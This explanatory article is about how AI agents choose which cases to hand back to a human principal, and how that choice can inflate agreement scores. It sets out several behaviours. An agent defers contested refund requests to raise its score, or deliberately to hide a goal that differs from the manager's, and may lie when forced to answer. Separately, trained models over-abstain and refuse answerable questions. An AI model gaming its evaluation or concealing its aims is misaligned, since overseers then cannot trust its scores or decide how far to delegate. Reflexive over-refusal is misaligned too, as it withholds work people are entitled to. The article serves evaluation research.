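# Gaming of selective deferral: when an agent chooses which cases to hand back to a human

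## When should an agent hand a case back to a human?

In selective deferral, an AI agent decides cases on a person's behalf but may hand some back. Deployers often judge such agents by agreement, meaning how often the agent's decision matches the one the person would have made. An agent can raise that score by handing back the cases on which it would probably have disagreed with the person. Gaming means choosing which cases to hand back by the effect on the agent's score rather than the benefit to the person, whether the agent plans this or training produces it. Gaming is hard to tell from good judgement, because an agent that follows the standard theory of deferral also hands back the cases it finds hard.

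Suppose an agent handles refund requests for the manager of an online shop. It reads the order, the customer's message and the shop's policy, then approves the refund, refuses it, or sends the request to the manager. The manager is the principal, the person the agent decides for and whose choices are the standard for judging its decisions. Sending her a request is deferral, which papers also call escalation or asking for help. Abstention is a broader term that covers any case where an agent declines to answer, whether or not someone else then answers. The deferral policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that determines which requests go to the manager.

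Suppose 100 requests arrive in a week, and the agent decides 80 and hands the other 20 back to its manager. The 80 are its kept cases, and its coverage, the share of all cases that it keeps, is 80%. The manager reviews the kept cases and finds that she would have decided 76 of them the same way, so the agent's selective agreement is 76 out of 80, or 95%. Full agreement is the share of all 100 requests on which the agent would match her if it had to decide every one. If it would have matched her on only 10 of the 20 deferred cases, full agreement is 86%. The system score measures the agent and manager together. It counts each deferred case as a match because the manager decides it herself, so the score is 76 plus 20 out of 100, or 96%.

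The week's records are enough to calculate all of these figures except full agreement, because the agent recorded no decision on the 20 deferred requests. Calculating full agreement would require forced answers, which are decisions the agent must record on cases it deferred or wanted to defer.

### Chow's rule and the price of abstaining

The classic answer to the question of when to abstain comes from pattern recognition. Chow set it out in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which relates the errors a recognition system makes to the cases it rejects. In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs a fixed amount λ. If the agent's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs λ, so the agent should abstain when

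1 − p > λ.

With λ at 0.1, the refund agent decides only requests on which it is at least 90% sure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents built on language models estimate their own reliability, gives this rule for values of λ below one half. When there are two possible answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so abstaining would never be worthwhile with a higher penalty. Some mistakes can also do more harm than others, as when wrongly refusing a loyal customer hurts the shop more than wrongly paying out. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* generalizes the rule to cover that case, so that the agent abstains when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

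The threshold in Chow's rule depends on the costs alone. The agent's skill affects only how many cases clear it.

Often nobody can quantify the downside of an abstention, but everybody knows how many requests the manager has time to read. The related field of selective classification starts from that limit and looks for the best accuracy at a given coverage, the share of cases the system answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a function that gives each case a confidence score. The system answers when the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, raises accuracy on the remaining cases. This is called the risk–coverage trade-off, where risk is the error rate on the cases the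 system answers.

An ideal selector would rank cases by the true probability that the classifier gets them right and hand back the lowest-ranked first. If every correct answer ranked above every wrong one, accuracy on the kept cases would stay at 100% until coverage exceeded the classifier's overall accuracy. Real systems do worse, and Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to several sources, including inherently ambiguous cases, classifiers too weak for the task, and confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order. They also found that a popular remedy, rescaling confidence so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, does little to fix the ordering because it rarely moves one case past another. An agent with crude confidence scores will therefore send the manager some easy requests and keep some hard ones, even without any ill intent.

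### Learning to defer

A fixed penalty for abstaining ignores how well the human would handle the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) make this criticism in *Predict Responsibly*, using the example of a model that detects melanoma and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so under Chow's rule it passes them on. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient does better when the model answers despite its uncertainty. Conversely, if the doctor knows an illness well, it can be better for the model to pass on cases more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest. Madras and colleagues proposed an alternative called learning to defer, which trains the model on the results of the whole system, including the human's decisions.

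Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the idea the mathematical form that later papers mostly use. Write x for what the agent can see of a case, y for the correct decision and m for the human's decision. The system has two parts. A classifier h proposes a decision h(x), and a rejector r settles who decides: r(x) = 0 keeps the case and r(x) = 1 defers it. A kept case costs 1 if the agent is wrong. A deferred case costs 1 if the human is wrong, plus an amount c for the trouble of asking. The system loss is the average over all cases:

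L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c) ]

Here 1{…} equals one when the statement in the braces is true and zero when it is false. To find the best rejector, take the cases one at a time. Keeping a case costs, on average, the probability that the agent is wrong about it. Deferring costs the probability that the human is wrong, plus c. The rejector should choose whichever is smaller, so it should defer when

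P(h(x) ≠ y | x) > P(m ≠ y | x) + c.

For other kinds of loss, the agent should likewise defer when the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking is below the agent's own expected loss. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states this rule for an already trained classifier that someone does not want to retrain, a common situation now that training large models is so expensive.

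Two requests show how this differs from Chow. Suppose that, as judged by an independent auditor, the agent is right about damaged parcels 70% of the time and the manager 75%, and that asking the manager is a tenth as bad as an error. The expected loss is 0.30 if the agent keeps a request about a damaged parcel and 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 if it defers, so it should keep the request despite being unsure. For a request about a forged receipt, the agent might be right 85% of the time and the manager 98%. The expected loss is then 0.15 for keeping and 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 for deferring, so the agent should defer, even though it is surer about this request than about the parcel.

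Gradient-based training can't teach a system to follow the rule by minimising the system loss directly, because that loss jumps between whole values and has no useful gradient. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as an extra answer alongside the ordinary ones. Every training example pushes up the score of the correct answer, and also the score of "defer" if the human got that example right. They proved that a system which minimises this substitute makes the same decisions as the optimal rule.

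The system loss does not depend on what the classifier would have predicted for a deferred case. Mozannar and Sontag treat this as a strength. In one of their examples, the data fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger group, and the classifier is too simple to fit both. Trained alone, the classifier compromises between the groups and probably fits neither. The best system leaves the larger group to the expert and uses the classifier's whole capacity to fit the smaller one. An agent trained this way could have poor full agreement because it and the expert divide the work sensibly.

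### Where the theory falls short

Most of these methods assume that the human is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A rejector trained on radiologists' average performance would defer too little early in the morning and too much late in the morning. Mou and colleagues give the rejector a running record of whether the human's recent decisions were right, which improved accuracy in their simulations. However, the record covers only deferred cases, and someone has to check those decisions afterwards.

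Deferral also forces a choice between two decision-makers who might do better together. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task with four possible labels, each determined by a combination of two yes-or-no facts. The machine sees one fact and the human sees the other, so each can narrow the labels to two and must then guess. Each is right half the time, and no deferral policy can raise the pair's accuracy above one half, though anyone who saw both facts would always be right. In the refund shop, the agent might have the customer's order history while the manager remembers a phone call. Handing over the request without the order history wastes that information.

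Finding a good pair of classifier and rejector is hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved that, even when some pair of linear classifier and linear rejector makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find one noticeably better than a coin flip, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The smooth substitutes used in training also have problems. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an image classifier a growing panel of simulated specialists, each good at five breeds of dog. Each addition made the panel more capable, but the system's accuracy fell because the training loss spread its weight over so many deferral options that the classifier no longer learned its own task properly. They also review earlier findings that, with a single expert, a positive penalty for asking can be enough to weaken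 the classifier, though specialised remedies exist for that case.

An agent that acts in several steps must decide when to hand a case back. Once the refund agent has paid the money out, the manager can do little about the case. Lin and colleagues point out that deferral is most valuable before an irreversible step, and that risk alone is a poor guide to when an agent should stop. Two half-finished tasks may be equally likely to fail, even if a simple question to the customer would rescue one and nothing would rescue the other. Asking such a question is clarification rather than deferral, because the agent keeps the decision.

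### When the principal's own choice is the yardstick

Learning to defer distinguishes the correct decision y from the human's decision m. Mozannar and colleagues stress this distinction with a chest X-ray example, in which the correct label could come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the system defers to a single radiologist who had no part in that consensus. The human can therefore be wrong, and the deferral rule takes this into account.

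Agreement scoring removes the difference. The refund agent's decision counts as correct if it matches the manager's, and on a deferred request the manager's decision can only match itself. She is right by definition on every case she receives. In the optimal rule her error probability becomes zero, and what remains is

P(h(x) ≠ m | x) > c.

The agent should defer whenever the chance of disagreeing exceeds the penalty for asking. This is Chow's rule, with that penalty in place of λ. Madras and colleagues had already proved the general result behind it, that learning to defer and learning to abstain at a fixed penalty have equivalent objectives if the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an infallible oracle.

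Who should handle the damaged parcel depends on whether the agent is judged by the auditor's standard or the manager's. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of disagreeing with the manager about it. By the auditor's standard, the agent should keep the request, because the manager is hardly more reliable. By the manager's standard, the agent should hand it back to her, because 0.30 exceeds 0.10. The second calculation leaves out the manager's own mistakes, and it would also leave out those of a radiologist at the end of a long morning.

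Several recent papers on language-model agents use this form or come close to it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, take the human's recorded preference as the truth. An escalated case costs the human some labour and a wrong decision costs her more. If the agent knows its own chances accurately, expected cost is lowest when it escalates every case on which its probability of being right falls below

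1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost).

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. In one task, the agent predicts whether a lender approved a loan application. Suppose it learns that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. If it predicts approval for such an applicant, it has a 9% chance of disagreeing with the lender. It should go ahead at a ratio of four to one, where the limit is 25%, but ask at twenty to one, where the limit is 5%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can escalate to a senior one, which may also be wrong. At the last step of a task, the junior should escalate if its belief that it is right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ the penalty for escalating and L the penalty for an error. Setting q to 1 gives the agreement rule used in the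 loan example.

When the principal is right by definition, only the penalty for asking, c, discourages deferral. If c is zero, the agent loses nothing by handing over every request on which it might disagree with the principal. In Mozannar and Sontag's training method, if the human is right on every example, every example raises the score of "defer". At the optimum, "defer" receives half of the total weight on every case and the ordinary answers divide the other half, so none of them can beat it and the trained system hands back every case. A designer who wants an agent to do any work under agreement scoring has to penalize it for asking or cap the number of cases it may return. The size of the penalty determines how likely disagreement must be before the agent defers.

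### Hard cases in the manager's queue

Some requests are contested cases, which agents with different goals, or reasonable people, would decide differently. Suppose a customer returns a coat after the deadline because of a death in the family. An agent that mainly aims to keep goodwill would pay the refund, and one that mainly aims to protect revenue would refuse. Almost by definition, an agent has a high chance of disagreeing with the manager on such requests. An agent that faithfully applies the agreement rule with the manager's true costs will send her most of these requests and keep the routine ones, and so will an agent that has learned to protect its score. The two agents therefore keep similar cases, and both sets lack the requests that would have revealed what each agent aims at.

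An agent may also defer heavily when it has no score to improve. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. For two models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini, this was near 55%, so they often acted on predictions little better than a guess. For four others it was about 91% or higher, and for two of those the fitted value was above 100%, which means that they tended to escalate even when near-certain. The basic prompts mentioned neither costs nor any reward for agreement, and the differences did not follow size or model family. Earlier training may well explain them, but escalating nearly everything in such a test does not show that a model is seeking a better score. In practice, some of the variation also comes from misjudgement, because an overconfident agent keeps cases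 that it should return, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

Whether deferral is sound or gaming depends on where the agent sets the threshold for handing cases back, relative to the principal's interests. Suppose reading a request costs the manager £3 of her time and a wrong decision costs the shop £30. She would want back every request on which the chance of disagreement is above 10%. If her scoring system doesn't penalise the agent for asking, the agent also scores better by returning requests at 4% or 2%, each of which costs her more in time than it saves in errors. To notice this, she would need to know how likely the agent was to disagree with her on the requests it returned, but deferring them removes that information. Chow's rule and learning to defer are designed to produce a queue full of difficult requests, so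 such a queue is not evidence of gaming.

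## How can handing back cases inflate an agent's agreement score?

Handing back hard cases can be good judgement, but it also removes them from the record a manager uses to judge her agent. In a hypothetical example, a manager receives 1,000 refund requests, of which 800 are routine and 200 are contested. Agent A shares her goal of keeping loyal customers. It would match her decision on 97% of the routine requests and 85% of the contested ones. Agent B aims to protect this quarter's revenue. Almost any shop would refund a parcel that arrived broken, so B would also match her on 97% of the routine requests, but it would match her on only 40% of the contested ones.

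If both agents decide every request, A matches her on 776 routine and 170 contested requests, while B matches her on 776 routine and 80 contested ones. Full agreement is therefore 94.6% for A and 85.6% for B. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the contested requests, where the agents' different goals affect their decisions.

Now suppose that B hands back all 200 contested requests while A still decides everything. B matches the manager on 776 of the 800 requests it decides, so its selective agreement is 97% at 80% coverage, higher than A's 94.6%. Its system score, which counts the deferred requests as agreement, is 976 out of 1,000, or 97.6%. B still has the same goal and would decide every request the same way as before if it had to decide them all.

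The inflation grows gradually as B defers more of the contested requests. The table shows B's scores, assuming it picks the requests to defer at random from the 200.

| Contested requests deferred by B | Selective agreement | System score | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 50 | 88.0% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| 100 | 90.7% | 91.6% | 85.6% |
| 150 | 93.6% | 94.6% | 85.6% |
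| 200 | 97.0% | 97.6% | 85.6% |

B's selective agreement overtakes A's 94.6% once B has deferred 165 contested requests. In general, deferring a case raises selective agreement if the agent's chance of matching the principal on that case is below its current average. To raise its score, the agent therefore has to identify such cases, or at least a kind of case on which it matches the principal less often.

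An agent can raise its system score even by deferring cases at random. Each deferral replaces a possible mismatch with a certain match, so the score rises on average whenever the agent had any chance of disagreeing. If B deferred 200 requests drawn at random from all 1,000, its selective agreement would stay at about 85.6% but its system score would rise to about 88.5%. If it deferred everything, its system score would be 100%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, make a similar point about the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that a language model answers wrongly. A model can lower this rate by withholding answers at random, without improving any of its decisions.

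The same thing happens with real classifiers. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) ran one image classifier with two confidence thresholds. The underlying predictions were identical, so the scores on all the images were too. With the stricter threshold, the classifier answered 20 percentage points fewer of the images, and its average score on those it answered was 0.06 higher, on a scale where a perfect prediction earns 1. In a separate simulation, they compared two classifiers with accuracies of 86% and 74% on all cases. On the cases each chose to answer, the accuracies were 86% and 81%, so abstention reduced the apparent gap by more than half.

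### What the record leaves open

Full agreement is a weighted average of agreement on the kept cases and agreement on the deferred ones:

full agreement = coverage × selective agreement + (1 − coverage) × agreement on deferred cases

For B this gives 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.776 + 0.080 = 0.856. Choe and colleagues use the same decomposition for classifiers that abstain and call the left-hand side the counterfactual score.

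The manager's records give her everything on the right-hand side except agreement on the deferred cases, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Putting in each extreme gives

coverage × selective agreement ≤ full agreement ≤ coverage × selective agreement + (1 − coverage).

B's full agreement therefore lies somewhere between 77.6% and 97.6%. The width of this range always equals the share of cases deferred, here 20 percentage points. A's 94.6% falls inside it, so the manager cannot tell which agent would agree with her more often if both had to decide every case. A selective agreement of 97% guarantees at least 90% full agreement only if coverage is about 93% or more.

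The two ends of the interval correspond to common ways of scoring. Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions has to value an abstention relative to a right and a wrong answer. Overall accuracy counts it as wrong, and the hallucination rate counts it as right. Scoring B's 200 deferrals in either way means assuming what B would have decided. Counting them as disagreements gives 77.6%, the bottom of the interval, and counting them as agreements gives the system score of 97.6%, the top.

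*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the general method behind such bounds, which economists call partial identification. It separates the imprecision of a small sample, which more data reduces, from the uncertainty caused by missing outcomes. More data doesn't reduce the second kind, because a larger sample also has more missing outcomes. If the manager tracked 100,000 requests instead of 1,000 and B still deferred a fifth of them, she would be missing 20,000 decisions and the interval would be just as wide.

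She can narrow the interval without new evidence on the deferred cases only by assuming something about them. A common assumption is that data are missing at random, which in Manski's sense means that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome is. Under this assumption, B would match her on 97% of the deferred requests too, so she would estimate its full agreement at 97%, which is 11.4 points too high. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible for data that researchers have merely observed. It is even less credible when the agent itself decides which outcomes will be missing and, under a sound deferral policy, chooses the cases on which it expects to disagree.

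Weaker assumptions are safer but narrow the interval less. The manager might assume that B does no better on deferred requests than on kept ones, which only lowers the top of the interval from 97.6% to 97%. She might also assume that B can't do worse than a coin flip on a yes-or-no question, but this would raise the bottom to 87.6% and exclude the true figure of 85.6%. A coin flip is a reasonable floor for an agent that shares her goal but lacks skill. B matches her on less than half of the deferred requests because it is competently pursuing a different goal, so the assumption fails for the kind of agent she most needs to detect.

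She could extrapolate from the contested requests B kept, but only if it kept some. Choe and colleagues show that if a classifier always abstains on some kind of input, the record isn't enough to recover its score across all inputs, because it could do arbitrarily badly on the kind it skips.

### Why the missing cases matter most for judging goals

The loss is much greater if the manager wants to know what B aims at than if she only wants a rough idea of its accuracy, for which a 20-point interval might be tolerable. An observation favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. On a routine request, the probability of a match is 0.97 for both A and B, and the probability of a mismatch is 0.03 for both, so the ratio is 1 whichever she observes. Eight hundred routine decisions, or any larger number, should therefore leave her as unsure as she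 was at the start about which agent she has.

Contested requests are different. A match is 0.85 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.1, times as likely from A as from B. A mismatch is 0.60 ÷ 0.15, or 4, times as likely from B as from A. Suppose the manager picks 20 of the deferred requests at random, requires the agent to record a decision on each, and finds that it agrees with her on 8. If the answers are independent of one another once the goal is fixed, and the agent answers as it would really have decided, the evidence favours B by

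(0.40 ÷ 0.85)⁸ × (0.60 ÷ 0.15)¹² ≈ 40,000 to 1.

Even if she initially thought A was a thousand times as likely as B, she should now think B is about 40 times as likely as A. If the agent had agreed on 17 of the 20, the average result for A, the evidence would have favoured A by about 5,700 to 1. In either case, the answers to 20 contested requests settle the question, while the 800 routine decisions provided no evidence for A or B.

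The example simplifies by giving both agents exactly the same agreement rate on routine requests. If B instead matched the manager on 96% of them, a record of 776 matches out of 800 would be only about three times as likely to come from A as from B. Small differences on routine cases add up slowly, and an evaluator could easily mistake such a difference for a slight difference in skill.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents that each had a description of the person they represented, suggests that easy agreement is common. The agents matched their principals better in scenarios where people tended to answer alike. The study's explanation is that the matching answer depended less on the description in those scenarios. The agents' answers were also more uniform than people's. A match in such a scenario is weak evidence that an agent has captured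 its own principal's views, because an agent built for somebody else would probably have matched too. The study compared descriptions of people rather than agents with different goals, so it supports the argument about routine cases only by analogy.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) make the point more formally in *Value Alignment Verification*, which studies how to test whether an agent's values match a person's. They represent values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent might be in. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in a given environment. For example, an agent that assigns zero to everything has no reason to prefer any action, so any behaviour is consistent with its values. Matching choices therefore don't establish that the agent shares the person's goals. A test can rule out reward functions, but a question helps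 only if some of the remaining candidates would lead to different answers. Brown and colleagues look for a short "driver's test" of such questions that any agent could take.

They also find that forced answers cannot verify exact alignment if the evaluator can only ask an agent which action it would take. The 40,000-to-1 ratio is decisive because the example allows only two hypotheses, A and B, and states how each would behave. In practice, the manager would also have to consider an agent that agrees with her on every contested refund but disagrees with her elsewhere.

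She might learn something from the deferrals themselves. If agents with A's goal usually decide contested requests and agents with B's goal usually return them, a queue full of contested requests suggests B's goal. Whether this works depends on how bad asking is compared with an error. If asking is 30% as bad, then under the rule for optimal deferral A should keep contested requests, where it has a 15% chance of disagreeing, and B should return them, where it has a 60% chance. If asking is only 10% as bad, both should return them, and the deferrals no longer distinguish the two. The inference also requires agents that know their own chances of disagreeing and take into account how bad asking is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observed uneven escalation, so a heavy queue could equally come from a cautious agent with the manager's own goal.

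### When is it gaming?

The manager actually considers an error ten times as bad as being asked, so she wants both agents to hand back the contested requests. B defers exactly those requests, but its 97% still overstates its full agreement by more than 11 points, so whether B is gaming the score depends on why it defers.

Deferral is gaming if the agent would stop deferring these cases once deferral no longer affected its score. A designer could test this by requiring the agent to answer every case, scoring all the answers, and still sending the deferred cases to the manager. An agent that defers for the manager's benefit would continue as before, while one that defers to raise its score would start keeping cases it used to hand back.

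The criterion is harder to apply if training has made deferral a habit. An agent rewarded for returning contested requests may keep returning them after the scoring changes. A test that changes the scoring only briefly would then find no difference and wrongly clear the agent. For a learned habit, evaluators need to know whether the agent would have acquired the same deferral policy if deferral had not affected its score during training. Finding out may require training a second copy under that condition.

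Agent B hands contested requests to the manager and decides routine ones itself, a pattern that can arise from honest uncertainty. An agent may not know what the manager would want when a customer misses the deadline because of a death in the family, so it asks her. Agent A may do this as readily as B. An agent may also be quite sure of its own view but hand over a case because it knows the manager would probably disagree. This is honest too, and it is about the best conduct she could hope for from an agent with B's goal.

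Training can produce the same pattern as a by-product, even if the agent doesn't know that a score exists. If reward comes only from matches on kept cases and asking carries no penalty, training reinforces whatever leads the agent to hand back requests where it often fails to match. Zhang and colleagues, among others, found a related effect in models that learn when to abstain from factual questions: the share of questions the models answer tends to collapse into a narrow, cautious range under different training incentives. When Zhang's group retrained one method with different rewards for abstaining, the share barely moved. Their experiments involved no principal or agreement score, so they aren't examples of gaming, but they show that a model's rate of abstention can come from the way training unfolds rather than from the rewards its designers set.

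Deliberate concealment is the explanation that requires the most of the agent. The agent would have to recognise that someone is judging it, foresee that its decision on the bereaved customer's coat would reveal its concern for revenue, and defer to hide that concern. This would take a fairly good model of both the manager and itself. Such an agent might also lie when required to answer, which would make the forced answers in the calculation above unreliable.

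The score doesn't show which of these explanations is true. Under each one, the agent can have 97% selective agreement, 80% coverage and a system score of 97.6%, and can defer exactly the same requests. But the right response depends on the explanation. If the agent is honestly uncertain, the manager may only need to read the queue. If the deferrals are a by-product of training, the reward needs to change. If the agent is concealing its goal, changing the reward might only teach it to hide that goal better.

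A pattern of late handovers does not by itself establish a motive, as a disputed example from driving shows. Choe and colleagues write that in 16 incidents Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, handed control back in the last seconds before a crash, "thus artificially inflating the safety metrics of the system". They cite *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), a document from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. It records that in 16 crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. It gives no reason for the timing and makes no claim about safety statistics.

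Tesla counts any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within five seconds before impact, according to a company statement quoted by the car-news site InsideEVs. Under that rule, a hand-over one second before impact would not improve the published figures. The safety researcher Philip Koopman describes the same five-second window in Tesla's later report on its Full Self-Driving system, though in *New Tesla FSD safety data* he raises many other objections to that report, including an overstated comparison with other vehicles. The late hand-overs may still have been dangerous, since a driver can do little in under a second. But a wish to improve the score cannot explain a late hand-over if the score already counts it against the system.

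### Is it harmless if the human decides the contested cases?

One might object that none of this matters, because the manager decides every contested request herself, so B's preference for revenue never affects a bereaved customer. On these 1,000 requests, the shop gets the same decisions from B as it would from A if A also returned the contested cases, and 976 of the final decisions match the manager's own either way. If B games its score by returning cases she would rather not see, it wastes some of her time, but she still decides those cases.

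The objection is right about those decisions, but it fails when someone uses the score to decide what else the agent may do. Suppose the manager sees 97% and, before going on holiday, tells the agent to stop sending her requests. Over the next 1,000 requests of the same kind, B would disagree with her on 144 and A on 54. If she instead moves the agent to a complaints desk where half the cases are contested, B would agree with her on 68.5% of cases and A on 91%. The 97% score she relied on included no contested cases, which are the ones where A and B differ.

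Choe and colleagues describe several situations in which people have evidence about the cases a system answers but come to depend on its hidden decisions in the cases it declines. A car's perception system may hand control to a driver who is not paying attention, so the car must act on the judgement it had withheld. A hospital may buy an image-reading service that passes difficult scans to a radiologist, then find scans on which the radiologist is also unsure or has a known bias. Someone may try the free version of a classifier, which declines hard inputs, before paying for one that answers everything.

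Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, explain why giving an agent wider authority requires so much more evidence. In their model, a principal decides whether to delegate to an agent whose beliefs and values she is uncertain about. It can be rational for her to delegate one kind of problem even if the agent's values differ considerably from hers, provided that it is accurate enough or has better options than she does. Delegating every kind of problem requires close to perfect alignment. They prove that this is rational only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to adopt its preferences between actions.

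By that standard, the manager can reasonably leave routine refunds to B for years, because she knows that it matches her on 97% of them and its goal makes no difference there. But the model also assumes that she chooses which problems to delegate. With selective deferral, the agent makes that choice case by case. If an update or a change in how B estimates its own confidence later leads it to keep some requests it used to return, its authority grows without her having decided that it should. She would have no evidence of how B handles those requests until it had started deciding them.

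## What training rewards push an agent to hand back too much?

How much an agent hands back after training depends partly on how much credit the score gives for deferral. Suppose the agent knows, for each case, the chance p that its decision would match the principal's, and defers whenever doing so raises its expected score. A designer can then calculate how much the agent would defer under any choice of score.

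### What each score pays for

The simplest reward is selective agreement, which doesn't account for the manager's time. It rises whenever the agent hands back a case whose p is below the current average. With n kept cases and S expected matches among them, the score goes from S/n to (S − p)/(n − 1). The higher average can put other cases below it. For example, five requests at 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% average 84.8%. Handing back the last one raises the average to 91%, so the request at 90% is now below it. If the agent carries on, it keeps only the request at 99%. If the designer enforces a minimum coverage, the agent drops to that minimum and keeps the cases with the highest p.

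A designer could instead score each case separately, with 1 for agreement, 0 for deferral and −λ for disagreement. Deciding then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the agent should decide only when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

Compared with matching the manager's decision, deferring loses 1 point and disagreeing loses 1 + λ. Acting therefore scores better on average only when the agent's chance of agreeing with her is above 50% at λ = 1, 75% at λ = 3 and 90% at λ = 9. This is Chow's rule in different units. If an error costs the manager £30 and reading a request costs her £3, λ = 9 is appropriate. If λ is set to 49 out of excessive caution, the threshold rises to 98%, and the agent hands back even routine requests on which it matches her 97% of the time. At λ = 0 deferring never scores better than acting, and rewards for acting alone lead to too little deferral instead.

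Some designers also reward the deferral itself. If a deferral earns d, the threshold becomes (λ + d)/(1 + λ). Crediting deferrals as agreement, as the system score does, sets d to 1 and the threshold to 100%, whatever λ is. Deferring then always scores at least as well as deciding, so the agent maximises its score by returning every case.

Training samples the model's responses, rewards them and makes those with higher rewards more likely, without calculating these thresholds. Several experiments in 2026 used rewards of this kind to teach language models when to abstain from questions with known answers, and some of the models ended up abstaining far more often than they would by following the formulas.

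### How far trained models overshoot

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model could give a number or say "I don't know", and earned 1 for a correct number, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, it was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. The critical penalty, above which abstaining from every problem earns more on average than answering every problem, was therefore 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or 2.34.

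With the penalty at a quarter of the critical value, two runs abstained on 1% and 3% of 500 new problems after training, compared with 2% before. At four times the critical value, both runs abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. The confidence threshold for answering at this penalty is about 90%, so a reward-maximising model would have kept answering the problems it was surest of. The original model's perfect results on some problems suggest that there were many it should have kept answering.

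*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead. The models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, earning 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second column of the table follows from the threshold formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B abstains | Qwen-3-4B abstains |
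|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5% before training and without the option to abstain. Granite's abstention rises sharply once the threshold passes its accuracy, while Qwen's accuracy is above every threshold in the table and its abstention rises more gradually. This fits the idea of a critical value, though the test set had only about 100 questions.

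In the same study, how often a model abstained before training also affected the result. Granite almost never abstained on a set of harder mathematics problems, so training had hardly any abstentions to reinforce, and a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left its abstention rate at zero. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. Training it with the same reward after that produced an abstention rate of 81.2%, and a reward of 0 produced a rate of 96.1%.

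A tiny reward for abstaining can be enough to make an agent decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. With no reward for abstaining, it declined 1.7% of the questions. With a reward of 0.05 it declined 99.9%, although answering would have earned a higher expected reward on any question where it had more than a 5% chance of being right. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of competent searching, it declined only 23.9% at a reward of 0.20 and 44.1% at 0.80. This second model was right about 55% of the time when no reward favoured abstention, so at 0.80 answering everything would have earned less than abstaining from everything, yet it still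 answered more than half of the questions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues attribute the models' bias towards refusing to effort, since a search takes many steps and a refusal takes one.

### Why training goes past the best policy

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such collapses. It starts from the fact that much of what a neural network learns about answering or abstaining applies to all questions at once, rather than being learned separately for each one.

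Suppose the refund agent trains with λ = 3, and half of its requests are easy and half are hard. It matches the manager on 95% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones. Deciding an easy request earns 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.80 on average, and deciding a hard one earns 0.30 − 3 × 0.70 = −1.80. The best policy decides only the easy requests and averages 0.40 over all requests. Deciding everything averages −0.50, and deferring everything averages 0. The losses on hard requests outweigh the gains on easy ones, so if training mainly adjusts a general tendency to decide, the agent starts to defer both kinds.

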